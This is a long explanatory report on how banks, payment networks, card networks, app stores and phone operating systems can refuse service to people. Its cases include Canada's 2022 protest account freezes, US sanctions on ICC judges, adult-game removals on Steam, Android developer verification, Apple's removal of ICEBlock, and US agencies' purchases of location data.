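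Most of the names came from the police. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, gave financial companies information about people whom the Ottawa and Ontario police were already investigating over the protests, and about trucks and other vehicles in downtown Ottawa. The police did not contact the suspects beforehand. In its *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022), the RCMP described those on the list as "influencers" in the protest and owners or drivers of vehicles who did not want to leave, and denied ever giving banks a list of donors.

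Identifying these people required no prediction, because they were sitting in trucks outside Parliament. The banks also had a duty to find other protesters among their customers, which was harder because it meant recognising them from financial records. The banks did not know how to do this and asked the RCMP, which told them to "leverage the news" and look at social media. A lawyer for the Canadian Bankers Association told a parliamentary committee that banks monitored accounts much as they do for money laundering and did not use leaked donor lists (openparliament.ca).

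Banks and credit unions froze few accounts of people who were not on the RCMP's lists. At a later hearing, the lawyer estimated that about 175 of the roughly 180 accounts that banks froze belonged to people on the lists. Credit unions froze about 10 more. Michael Hatch of the credit unions' association said the accounts of people not on the RCMP's list could be counted on one hand, and called freezing an account "the nuclear option".

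Official totals differ, partly because they count different things. A minister's written answer on openparliament.ca includes credit cards and lines of credit. *No one's auto insurance was suspended under the Emergencies Act* (Gambrill, 2023) reports that the public inquiry the law required after the emergency gave a slightly higher number.

| Source | What it counted | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
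| Federal Court of Appeal | People and organisations | About 57 | Not given |
| Federal Court of Appeal | Accounts | About 257 | Not given |
| Minister's answer | Accounts, cards and credit lines, up to 21 February | About 280 | C$7.9 million |
| Inquiry, quoted by Gambrill | Accounts | About 290 | About C$8 million |
| Bank and credit union associations | Accounts | About 190 | Not given |

A payment processor held C$3.8 million of the C$7.9 million frozen. The remaining C$4.1 million averages roughly C$15,000 for each of the other accounts and cards. The court's figures give an average of four or five accounts per person or organisation. About 500 trucks and other vehicles were in downtown Ottawa when the emergency began, so most participants probably kept full use of their money.

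The freezes were short. By 22 February, the RCMP was telling banks it no longer believed the people on its list were taking part, and the order lapsed the next day when the government ended the emergency. In evidence to the House of Commons, the bankers' association said banks unfroze accounts when the police told them people had left. A few accounts stayed frozen under separate court orders. The association also said banks would probably keep a note of the freeze in the customer's file, the National Observer reported.

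Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, found most of the economic measures appropriate but criticised the lack of rules for unfreezing accounts. If the aim was to persuade protesters to leave, they needed to know that leaving would restore access to their money. Rouleau also called it "clearly unjust" that people with no connection to the protests lost access to accounts they shared with a protester, according to Canada Local News' *Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest* (2023). The government later argued in court that exempting joint accounts would have given protesters an easy way round the order. If Marta had joined such a protest, a bank could have cut her off from an account she shared with her partner only by freezing her partner's money too.

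The government had also threatened to suspend the insurance on protesters' trucks, and the order allowed it. But the police never sent their lists to insurers, because drivers without insurance would have found it harder to leave.

It is difficult to say how much the freezes helped end the protest. Police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles between 17 and 21 February, which would probably have ended it without the freezes. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest of the blocked crossings, on 13 February, before the order existed.

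### What the inquiry and the courts decided

The Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) concluded that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency. Commissioner Rouleau reached this conclusion with some reluctance and added that "reasonable & informed people could reach a different conclusion" (quoted in CPAC's *The Commission's Report*, 2023).

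In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the government had lacked the authority to invoke the Emergencies Act. He also ruled that freezing an account was a "seizure" under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, according to JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024).

In January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on the emergency but disagreed about the freezes. It reasoned that the Charter's protection against unreasonable seizure covers privacy and not property, and that the police learn nothing about a customer from a freeze alone. But it held that the exchange of information violated the Charter, because the order had turned banks into agents of the police, who could receive customers' financial details without a warrant and use them as evidence of a crime. The judges found the suggestion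 that banks might identify protesters from news reports and social media "troubling in the extreme". They listed safeguards the government could have included, such as independent approval before anyone shared the data and a way for customers to challenge their designation.

If that reasoning stands, this part of the Charter limits how a Canadian government identifies people and links records about them, but not its power to have banks refuse them service. The older Canadian Bill of Rights might limit that power, but this remains untested. The province of Saskatchewan argued that freezing accounts without due process broke the Bill, but the judges declined to decide because the two men in the case whose accounts had been frozen had not raised the argument.

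On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to its *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The government says the lower courts judged its decision with hindsight, according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The deadlines for written arguments run to May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date.

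### Sanctions on judges in The Hague

The International Criminal Court prosecutes individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024, its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The United States, which is not a member of the court, objected to the warrants and to an earlier investigation that could have covered Americans in Afghanistan. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials. By the end of that year, the US had sanctioned eight of its judges and three prosecutors, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

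The order forbids Americans and American companies from providing money, goods or services to anyone on the list, wherever that person lives. Canada's order applied only to financial companies, but this ban also covers phone makers, email providers and booking sites.

Beti Hohler, one of the judges, told European parliamentarians that her Apple ID, iCloud, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts "have all been blocked or cancelled", according to Justice Info's *Life under sanctions*. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards and her Amazon and Google accounts, according to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the US sanctioned on 20 August 2025, could no longer use most bank cards even in Europe, where nearly all cards depend on Visa or Mastercard. Corlin (2026), in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court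 judge's daily life into a nightmare*, describes his situation as an example of the risk in Europe's reliance on American services. Expedia also cancelled Guillou's booking for a hotel in France, his own country. Guillou compared the experience to going back to the 1990s, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*.

Some European companies refused the judges too, although American sanctions do not bind them directly. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, calls this overcompliance. A European bank closes a sanctioned person's account because it fears for its business in the United States. Its fear is reasonable, because the order also allows the American government to sanction anyone who gives a listed person material support. The bank could lose access to dollars if it kept the customer, which would be a much greater loss than one account.

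People cut off from Visa and Mastercard can still pay by bank transfer in euros or through iDEAL, a Dutch service that pays online shops directly from the buyer's bank account, but both require a bank that is willing to keep them as customers. Dutch debit cards are of little help because they also carry the Visa or Mastercard brand. France and Germany have domestic card networks that work at home. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had moved his email to the Swiss provider Proton after losing his Microsoft account. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court.

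The European Union's blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions, but only those that the EU has listed. Guillou asked the EU to use it in this case. If the EU did, a bank would have to choose between a European penalty and an American one, and many would probably fear the American one more.

The sanctions have made the judges' lives much harder, but there is no sign that they have changed how the judges rule. Prost and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge also on the list, both said the reprisals would not affect the court's work. Refusing someone services prevents certain acts, such as booking a hotel through Expedia, but a judge does not need such services to sign a warrant.

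### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

The pressure on game shops in 2025 came from a campaign group, not a government. Collective Shout, an Australian organisation that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, wrote an open letter criticising executives at PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other companies for allowing the sale of games that depict rape and incest. *Mastercard denies pressuring game platforms, Valve tells a different story*, a news report reposted by aggregoctt, describes the letter and what followed.

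In July 2025, Steam, the largest shop for PC games, began requiring developers to comply with the standards of its payment processors and of card networks and banks, as 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* describes. Steam removed several hundred games. Soon afterwards itch.io, a smaller shop that many independent developers use, hid its adult games from search and browsing while it checked them. Some of the games may have been illegal elsewhere, but they were legal in the United States, where Steam's owner, Valve, is based.

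Each company had its own account of who decided.

| Company | Role | Its account |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | Card network | It allows all lawful purchases, and it neither evaluated games nor required restrictions |
| Visa | Card network | It does not moderate what shops sell and cannot see the specific goods |
| Valve | Owner of Steam | Processors rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited a Mastercard rule |
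| itch.io | Shop | It had to act because of its payment processors |
| Stripe | Processor for itch.io | According to itch.io, Stripe's banks would not allow sexually explicit content |

Visa answered in an email to customers, reported by GameGrin, and Mastercard in a public statement on 1 August. Valve replied the same day, saying that it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly but that Mastercard spoke only to the processors and their acquiring banks. The processors and banks then cited Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025).

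That rule forbids merchants to submit illegal transactions and any others that Mastercard, at its sole discretion, believes may damage its reputation. Mastercard's claim that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network" is hard to reconcile with this rule. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* suggests that the company can explain the discrepancy by its position in the payment chain, since it neither issues cards nor signs up merchants.

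All the statements may still be literally true. Mastercard may never have examined a game, and an acquirer that had read the rule and the open letter may have decided not to risk a fine. The processor then passed on the acquirer's worry, and the shop removed the games, without anyone having to order a ban. The threat to Steam was real. Valve later said that PayPal's acquiring bank for some currencies had stopped processing Steam payments in early July, so customers who paid in those currencies could not use PayPal for any game on Steam.

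Visa's remark that it does not see the goods also explains why the shops removed the games themselves. A payment network can put pressure on Steam as a whole, but only Steam knows which titles it sells. Removing the games did not require any company to identify individual buyers.

The campaign reduced what people could buy, but did not stop adult games altogether. Itch.io began relisting free adult games within weeks and planned to bring back paid ones slowly while it talked to processors, according to Console & PC Gaming. Collective Shout claimed credit for Steam's new rule. The sequence of events supports that claim, although the processors may already have been uneasy about the games.

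### Rules against refusing customers

Some countries limit a bank's freedom to refuse customers. Canadian banks must open a basic account for almost any consumer, subject to some exceptions, as the minister noted in the answer on frozen accounts. EU law gives every legal resident a similar right. A bank may refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules, but a US sanctions listing is not among the grounds for refusal. For accounts opened since April 2026, British banks must normally give 90 days' notice and a written explanation before closing them.

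The United States has no general right to a bank account. In August 2025, President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", defined in the order as refusing services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of political objections to the customer's lawful business. He told bank regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in their supervision, and to look for past refusals and punish them. In December 2025, one of the regulators reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries, including firearms, coal and adult entertainment, between 2020 and 2023.

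The order might help a gun shop whose bank has closed its account. It is less clear that it would help a game developer, because an acquirer that fears a fine or bad publicity can say its reason is commercial, not political. It does not help the judges in The Hague, because American law requires the refusals in their case. Banks keep the power to refuse, but the order gives the government more influence over how they use it, which protects customers only as long as the government wants to protect them.

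### Other ways to pay

Brazil and India have built payment systems that do not need the card networks. Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020 and required every large bank to join. A customer scans a code or types the shop's key, which can be a phone number, and the money moves between bank accounts in seconds. India's UPI, which has run since 2016, works similarly and handles more than 20 billion payments a month. A group of banks owns the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI.

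Brazil's Pix and India's UPI bypass Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, but both still rely on banks, and each creates a new point of control. Brazil's central bank settles Pix payments and keeps the directory that links keys to accounts. Brazilian judges can freeze a person's money at many banks at once through one electronic system. In India, two American-owned apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, start about four fifths of UPI payments. Indian banks have also frozen small traders' accounts at police request because a customer had paid them with money from a suspected fraud, though the traders had no way of knowing this.

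Pix and UPI shift the power to block payments to national institutions. This protects Brazilians and Indians from a decision in Washington or at Mastercard's headquarters, but makes it easier for their own governments to control payments. Residents are still better off with both a card and instant transfers than with only one of them, provided that different authorities control the two systems. If both draw on the same bank account, freezing that account stops both.

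Cash comes closest to avoiding the control payment companies have, because no company has to approve a cash payment. A European Central Bank study found that people in the euro area used cash for 52% of their payments in shops in 2024. But most people get their cash from a bank account, so an account freeze like Canada's leaves them with only the cash they already hold. Cash also can't be used to buy a game online, and from July 2027 EU law will cap cash payments to businesses at €10,000.

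Cryptocurrency works over the internet, and bitcoin has no company that can decline a payment. But people who earn wages in ordinary money usually buy bitcoin through an exchange that checks their identity and obeys the police. In February 2022 the RCMP told Canadian companies to stop dealing with a list of digital wallets that it linked to the protests. Stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar, do have an issuer, and the largest issuers can freeze coins in a particular wallet. Few shops accept any cryptocurrency. Steam took bitcoin for about a year and a half and stopped in December 2017, blaming high fees and unstable prices.

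The digital euro, which does not exist yet, would be electronic money issued by the European Central Bank. The bank said in October 2025 that it could start a pilot in mid-2027 and issue the currency in 2029 if legislators passed the necessary law in 2026. Shops would generally have to accept it. Banks and other payment companies would handle online payments and the central bank would settle them, so a European authority could still have a person's payments refused, but an American one would find it much harder. The plan also includes offline payments, in which two devices exchange money directly and only the payer and the payee know the details, much like cash. However, people would have to load the money from an account first, and if they used a phone, they would depend on its maker.

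### The three cases and the six conditions

| Condition | Canada, 2022 | International Criminal Court | Game shops, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Met for money in accounts, but not for cash | Met for cards and most large online services | Largely met for online sales |
| Identification | Met for people on police lists; weak for the rest | Met, because the US publishes the names | Met for shops; not attempted for buyers |
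| Joined records | Partly met, through police and banks exchanging data | Hardly needed | Not met; networks cannot see the goods |
| Selective refusal | Met for people, but it also hit joint account holders | Met for people, not for particular acts | Met for types of game |
| No usable alternative | Partly met for about a week | Partly met; transfers and cash remain | Not met for most buyers, harder for developers |
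| Common direction | Met by law for eight days | Met for American companies, and partly for others through fear | No single authority |

Of the three cases, the US sanctions come closest to the kind of control the question describes. They reach named people through payment companies, phone makers and online services at the same time, even in countries whose governments oppose the sanctions. But they would be hard to apply to large numbers of people. The US has to investigate and name each person and defend each listing, and its power over European banks depends on those banks deciding that one customer is not worth the risk. If the US listed a million Europeans, the banks would have much more to lose by complying, and European governments would have a much stronger reason to build their own payment system.

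Canada had the legal authority to freeze far more people's accounts than it did. The police chose to name 57 people and organisations, and the banks found almost nobody else, partly because financial records did not reliably show who was protesting. A bank can see that a customer bought fuel in Ottawa, but not whether she then used her vehicle to block a road. Better models of spending might narrow the list of candidates, but they would also flag relatives, delivery drivers and journalists. The order gave banks immunity if they froze the wrong account.

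No government ordered the game shops to act, and there was no list of people to refuse. Their case bears on the condition that the companies act in a common direction, which competitors are unlikely to meet on their own. Two shops, several processors and their banks all acted the same way within a few weeks because each feared the next company in the chain. That fear was enough to remove a category of legal products from sale, and nobody would admit to the developers that they had made the decision.

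## Android's checks on apps, developers and devices

Visa could not see which games people were buying on Steam. The companies that maintain phone operating systems are better placed to monitor what people install, because their software handles every app the owner tries to install and can block it. Google maintains Android, which runs on most of the world's smartphones, and Apple maintains iOS, which runs on iPhones.

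### How a phone decides what may run

Phones rely on digital signatures. A manufacturer or developer signs software with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the software and that nobody has changed it since.

When Marta switches on her phone, each piece of software checks the next.

1. The processor runs a small program that the factory wrote into it permanently. This program checks the signature on the bootloader, the software that starts the operating system.
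2. The bootloader checks the signature on the operating system.
3. The operating system keeps checking its own files as the phone reads them, so it also detects later tampering.
4. Whenever Marta installs an app, the operating system checks the app's signature.

Some manufacturers let owners unlock the bootloader, which erases everything on the phone, and install a different operating system. Google allows this on its Pixel phones, but Apple does not on iPhones.

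Apple issues the certificates that iPhone developers use to sign apps, so it knows who they are and can cancel a certificate. Android developers can create their own signing keys. An Android signature shows that an update comes from the same source as the original app, but until 2026 a developer who avoided Google's store could stay anonymous. Android owners could also get apps from a website or a small independent store (sideloading).

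Most people use only the main app store, where Google or Apple reviews apps before listing them. If the company removes an app, installed copies usually keep working but get no more updates, and nobody can download the app again.

### One request from a banking app

These checks protect the phone from altered software, but they don't show other companies whether the phone has passed. When Marta sends her sister €400, her bank may want to know. It can use remote attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically to a distant service that it runs approved hardware and software. On Android, most apps do this through a Google service called Play Integrity.

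1. The banking app turns the payment details into a short code, so that nobody can reuse Google's answer for a different payment.
2. The app passes the code to Google's software on the phone.
3. Google's software collects evidence about the phone and sends it to Google's servers. The evidence includes a statement, signed by a key in the phone's secure hardware, about whether the bootloader is locked and which operating system started.
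4. Google's servers assess the evidence and return an encrypted verdict that the app cannot read or alter.
5. The app sends the verdict to the bank with the payment.
6. The bank asks Google's servers to decrypt the verdict. It shows the code, whether the app is a version that Google Play distributes, and which level of trust the phone meets.
7. The bank checks that the code matches the payment, then approves it, asks Marta for more proof or refuses.

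| Level | What the phone needs on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| Basic | It passes simple checks, but may run an operating system that Google has not approved |
| Device | Its hardware confirms that the bootloader is locked and that it runs a certified manufacturer's system |
| Strong | It meets the device level and has had a security update within the past year |

The bank chooses which level to require. A certified phone can meet the device level even if it has had no security update for three years, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android designed for security, meets only the basic level. Meeting the device level is therefore better evidence that Google has approved a phone than that the phone is safe.

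The verdict does not include Marta's name, but the bank knows who she is because she has logged in. Google's device recall feature also lets a developer store three yes-or-no marks about a phone on Google's servers. The marks survive a factory reset, so an app that has blocked a phone for fraud can identify it after somebody wipes and resells it.

### What Google now requires of developers

Google announced in August 2025 that it would verify the identity of all developers whose apps run on certified Android devices (Frey, 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*). Certified devices are those Google has approved, including most Android phones outside China.

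Google's *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe* says developers must give their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may have to upload government identification. They then register each app's identifier and submit a copy of the app signed with their private key, which links the key to a verified person or organisation. According to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*, the fee is $25, and organisations also need a business number, which can take up to 28 days to get. Apps that employers install on phones they manage are exempt.

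Frey compared the process to an identity check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google uses it to check who the developer is, not to review what the app does.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Verification opens to all developers |
| June 2026 | Google begins installing the software that checks registration on most Android devices |
| August 2026 | A procedure for installing unregistered apps begins to reach phones |
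| 30 September 2026 | Checks begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand |
| January 2027 | Worldwide rollout begins |

The checks that began in September are narrower than Google first planned. In March, Matthew Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, wrote in a series of blog posts, *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), that every app would have to be registered in the four countries. By June, he had limited the first phase to seven stores, those of Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion.

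Google's *Android developer verification* page says the rules in force since 30 September protect people who install apps from participating stores, and this was still the position in early December 2026. *Google’s new Android sideloading rules are live* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that phones in the four countries were blocking apps from unverified developers, without limiting this to those stores. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) quotes Google as saying the worldwide rollout will also start with the seven stores and then take several months to reach every source of apps.

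Registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installations, according to Google. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, points out that the rest is a small number "unless the app is yours". The share is also a weak measure of control, because an app that a government wanted to suppress might have few users, and its developer would have more reason than most to stay anonymous.

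### Installing an unregistered app

Owners can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. They turn on the hidden developer settings, choose to allow unverified apps, confirm that nobody is coaching them, and restart the phone. They then wait 24 hours, return to the settings and confirm their identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN. After that they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Forsythe explains that restarting cuts off any phone call or remote connection a scammer may be using and that the delay gives the victim time to think.

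People can also install apps from a computer with a developer tool called ADB, which has no waiting period. Students and hobbyists can share their apps on up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. In November, Google raised that limit from 20.

The delay matters little for a photo editor but more for an app that people need the same day, such as one showing where police are stopping people at a demonstration. Anyone who has already completed the procedure and chosen "indefinitely" can install the app at once, but few people are likely to go through the procedure before they need to.

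### The dispute over fraud

Google argues that anonymity lets scammers release another fake banking app under a new name after the company takes one down. Verification would make this harder, since they would need a new identity each time. Banks in Brazil and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan, according to Frey.

Google's published evidence is thin. Frey wrote in 2025 that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and Forsythe put the ratio at over 90 times in March 2026. Neither gave the underlying numbers or said how much of the malware an identity check would have stopped. Forsythe also cited worldwide scam losses of $442 billion a year, but that figure covers all scams, most of which need no app.

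F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, is the best-known critic of Google's registration requirement for developers. It usually compiles each app from the published source code and has no user accounts. In a September 2025 statement, F-Droid argued that it could not force volunteer developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps itself would amount to taking over the right to distribute them. It concluded that Google's motive was control, not security. Without registration, F-Droid could not deliver new versions in the normal way, and existing users would miss updates, according to TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*.

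Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, adds that Google already scans phones for malware without knowing who wrote the apps, and that criminals can register while dissidents often can't. Some evidence supports the claim about criminals. Google has required developers on its own store to verify their identities since 2023, yet the security company Zscaler counted 239 malicious apps there, with 42 million downloads, in the year to May 2025. The checks may still have kept many others out, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

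The campaign exaggerates when it says that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out", since the campaign's own page describes the advanced flow. Its best point is that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android, so Google could make the flow harder to use or remove it on phones people already own. Google has repeatedly promised to keep sideloading, but owners have no guarantee beyond that promise.

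F-Droid was still operating when the checks began. A few days earlier, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) described a completely rewritten version of the F-Droid app. Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores. The main test for F-Droid will come in 2027, when the rule extends to apps from every source.

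Google's help page says the programme will not change how the company responds to government requests for information. But governments will be able to request more information, because Google will hold the names of developers who previously dealt only with their users.

### Apple and the removal of ICEBlock

Apple has controlled app installation on iPhones since it opened its App Store in 2008. The European Union loosened that control with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies. Since March 2024, people in the EU have been able to install iPhone apps from rival stores. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple opens iOS to rival app stores in Brazil* that Apple agreed to similar changes in Brazil to settle an antitrust case.

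Even when an app comes from a rival store, Apple has to approve it for basic safety before an iPhone will install it. In 2025 Apple withdrew its approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app that a rival European store was distributing, citing rules related to government sanctions. A second store can therefore protect a developer from Apple's commercial rules, but it gives much less protection from a government that can give Apple orders.

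In most countries, including the United States, iPhone owners have no alternative to Apple's App Store. ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people alert nearby users to sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. It had more than a million users when Apple removed it on 2 October 2025, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple do so.

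Officials said the app endangered officers. Eight days earlier, a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps that tracked agents. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, and it also removed similar apps. The developer, Joshua Aaron, argued that reporting where officers are is protected speech, much like warning other drivers of a speed trap. He sued the government in December 2025, claiming it had illegally pressured Apple.

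No court had ordered the removal, and the government did not need to know who used the app. People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it, but nobody else could get it. Websites can still collect reports of sightings, but they are easier to block and less convenient for sending alerts. Google removed some similar apps from its store around the same time and said the Justice Department had not asked it to.

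Apple has given way to other governments as well. In 2019 it removed a map app that Hong Kong protesters used to avoid police, after criticism in Chinese state media. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a tactical-voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after the authorities threatened the companies' staff in Russia.

### Linking devices to people

Checks on apps and phones do not identify who is holding the phone. New child safety laws could change that by requiring operating systems or app stores to tell apps how old a user is.

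California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, applies from January 2027. It requires operating systems to ask for a user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account, and to tell apps which of four age groups the user belongs to. The person setting up the account can simply type in a date, so the law does not tie the device to a legal identity.

Texas went further with a 2025 law that requires app stores to verify ages and link each child's account to a parent's. If Marta's family lived there, she or her partner would have to approve every app their children downloaded. A federal judge blocked the law on free-speech grounds in December 2025, days before it would have taken effect, and the state appealed. Utah has passed a similar law.

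Google (2026) promotes an interface called Age Signals, which gives an app a user's age range, as a way to deliver age-appropriate experiences on its store. An age range reveals little by itself. Verification is a greater risk to privacy, because a store that has to confirm an adult's age may ask for an identity document or a payment card, and can then connect that person's name to their downloads.

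Attestation gives people a strong reason to keep an approved phone, because many banking apps and Google's own contactless payment service don't work on phones below Google's device level. Governments may add other reasons. In July 2025 the published design for an EU age-verification app listed Google's integrity check as a planned feature, and owners of phones with independent operating systems objected that it would shut them out of age-restricted services.

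In 2023 several Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have extended attestation to the web by letting a website request proof that a visitor was using an unmodified browser and device. They wanted to detect bots and fraud without tracking people. Rival browser makers, including Mozilla and Brave, objected that sites could use it to turn away unusual browsers or people who block advertisements.

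The engineers had foreseen this problem and suggested withholding the proof from a small random share of visits, so that a site that turned away everybody without it would also lose ordinary customers. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and limited its plans to web pages displayed inside Android apps. Apple devices have supported a milder form of web attestation since 2022. They can give websites a token showing that the device is genuine, which lets their owners skip some of the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. A visitor without a token can still solve the puzzle.

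### Chips and their location

Chip makers supply the processor where a phone's start-up checks begin, but the phone's manufacturer normally decides whose signature it accepts. Proposals to give chip makers more control concern the chips that train and run large AI models. To prevent smuggling, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request can be at most 1,500 km away. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to do this. Such checks could affect which companies and countries have enough computing power to train large models. They would have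 almost no effect on individuals' behaviour, because the chips sit in data centres that serve many people, and a chip's location does not reveal whose request it is processing.

### The six conditions on phones

Android and iOS together run nearly every smartphone, so Google and Apple can set rules for most phones. Google's rule does not apply to most Android phones in China, which come without Google's services. Laptops and desktop computers can still run almost any program, although fewer people now rely on them for everyday tasks.

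Google and Apple can identify developers better than users. A phone account often has a real name, phone number and payment card attached, but some people share a tablet or use an account that a relative set up. Age verification would reduce this uncertainty about who is using a device. The companies combine few of their records with those of other intermediaries. When Marta's banking app requests attestation, the bank learns that her phone is approved and Google learns that the app made the request, but Google does not learn from the request how much money she sent.

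Apple and Google target specific apps much more precisely than specific people when they refuse software. Apple removed ICEBlock from its store for everyone, including people who only wanted to avoid a street with a police operation. Either company can also close one person's account, as happened to the sanctioned judges in The Hague. Google could probably make its checking software refuse an app on one phone and allow it on another, but there is no evidence that it does this.

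Alternative operating systems such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS avoid Google's developer checks. Installing one takes a compatible phone, a few hours and some confidence, and banking apps and contactless payments may stop working. Some banks accept GrapheneOS by checking the phone's hardware attestation directly instead of relying on Google's verdict, which shows that a secure phone doesn't need Google's approval. For Marta, buying a cheap second phone would be easier than replacing the software on her current one. She could also use websites instead of apps for most things, unless the sites start requiring attestation too.

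It is unusually easy for the US government to make Apple and Google act alike, because both companies are American. It got ICEBlock removed by demanding it, and a sanctions order legally binds both companies. Other governments can threaten local staff or sales, and several have succeeded. But governments also push in opposite directions. In 2026, Brazil's competition authority got Apple to open the iPhone to rival app stores, and Brazil became one of the first four countries where Google began to check Android developers, with the support of the country's banks.

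## United States agencies' purchase and AI analysis of personal records

The American government got Apple to remove the ICEBlock app without finding out who used it. When US agencies want to know about particular people, they can demand records from the companies that hold them, often with a court's permission. They can also buy records on the open market without asking a court. Since 2025 they have spent more on software that combines such records, and language models are now cheap enough that software could eventually read everyone's.

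### From a weather app to an analyst's screen

Most of the location data on the market comes from advertising. Suppose Marta lives in Ohio and opens a free weather app.

1. The app has room for an advertisement, so it sends a request to an online auction. The request typically contains the name of the app, the phone's advertising identifier (a long number that lets companies recognise the phone) and often its location.
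2. The auction company passes the request to many possible advertisers, who bid within a fraction of a second.
3. The winner shows Marta an advertisement. The losers have received the same data, and some companies take part mainly to collect it.
4. Data brokers combine these records with others from code inside apps, and sell them.
5. A contractor loads the records into a search tool and sells access to an agency. An analyst can draw a shape around a building, list the phones that were there on a certain afternoon and follow each one home.

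The identifier isn't a name, but a home address and a workplace are usually enough to supply one.

Agencies also buy records of browsing and purchases. In January 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that it bought some records of domestic internet traffic. These show which computers were in contact, but not what they exchanged. In 2025, 404 Media reported that the Airlines Reporting Corporation, which settles payments between airlines and travel agencies, had sold passengers' flight and payment records to the border agency. The company later said it would end the programme.

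A gap in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes some of this possible. The law bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without a subpoena or something stronger. But it lets them pass most records, other than the content of messages, to private buyers, who may then sell them to the government. Other rules still apply to the companies, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in favour of fines against AT&T and Verizon for selling access to their customers' locations, according to the technology site Techdirt.

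### The Carpenter ruling and what it left open

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection didn't cover bank records or the phone numbers a person dials, because the customer had already given them to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

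In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court called this a search, reasoning that a phone goes almost everywhere its owner does and that people don't really choose to share its location with the phone company. It described the decision as narrow and did not overturn the older cases. The case concerned records that the government had forced companies to hand over, so agencies continued to buy similar records from brokers.

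The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police looking for the man who robbed a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant ordering Google to list the phones within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. The majority held that this too was a search, even though it covered only a couple of hours. Google's records were more revealing than the phone company's records in *Carpenter*, because they located a phone to within about 20 metres an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day. The government argued that users had volunteered the data, but the Court pointed out that Google repeatedly pressed them to switch on the feature that collected it.

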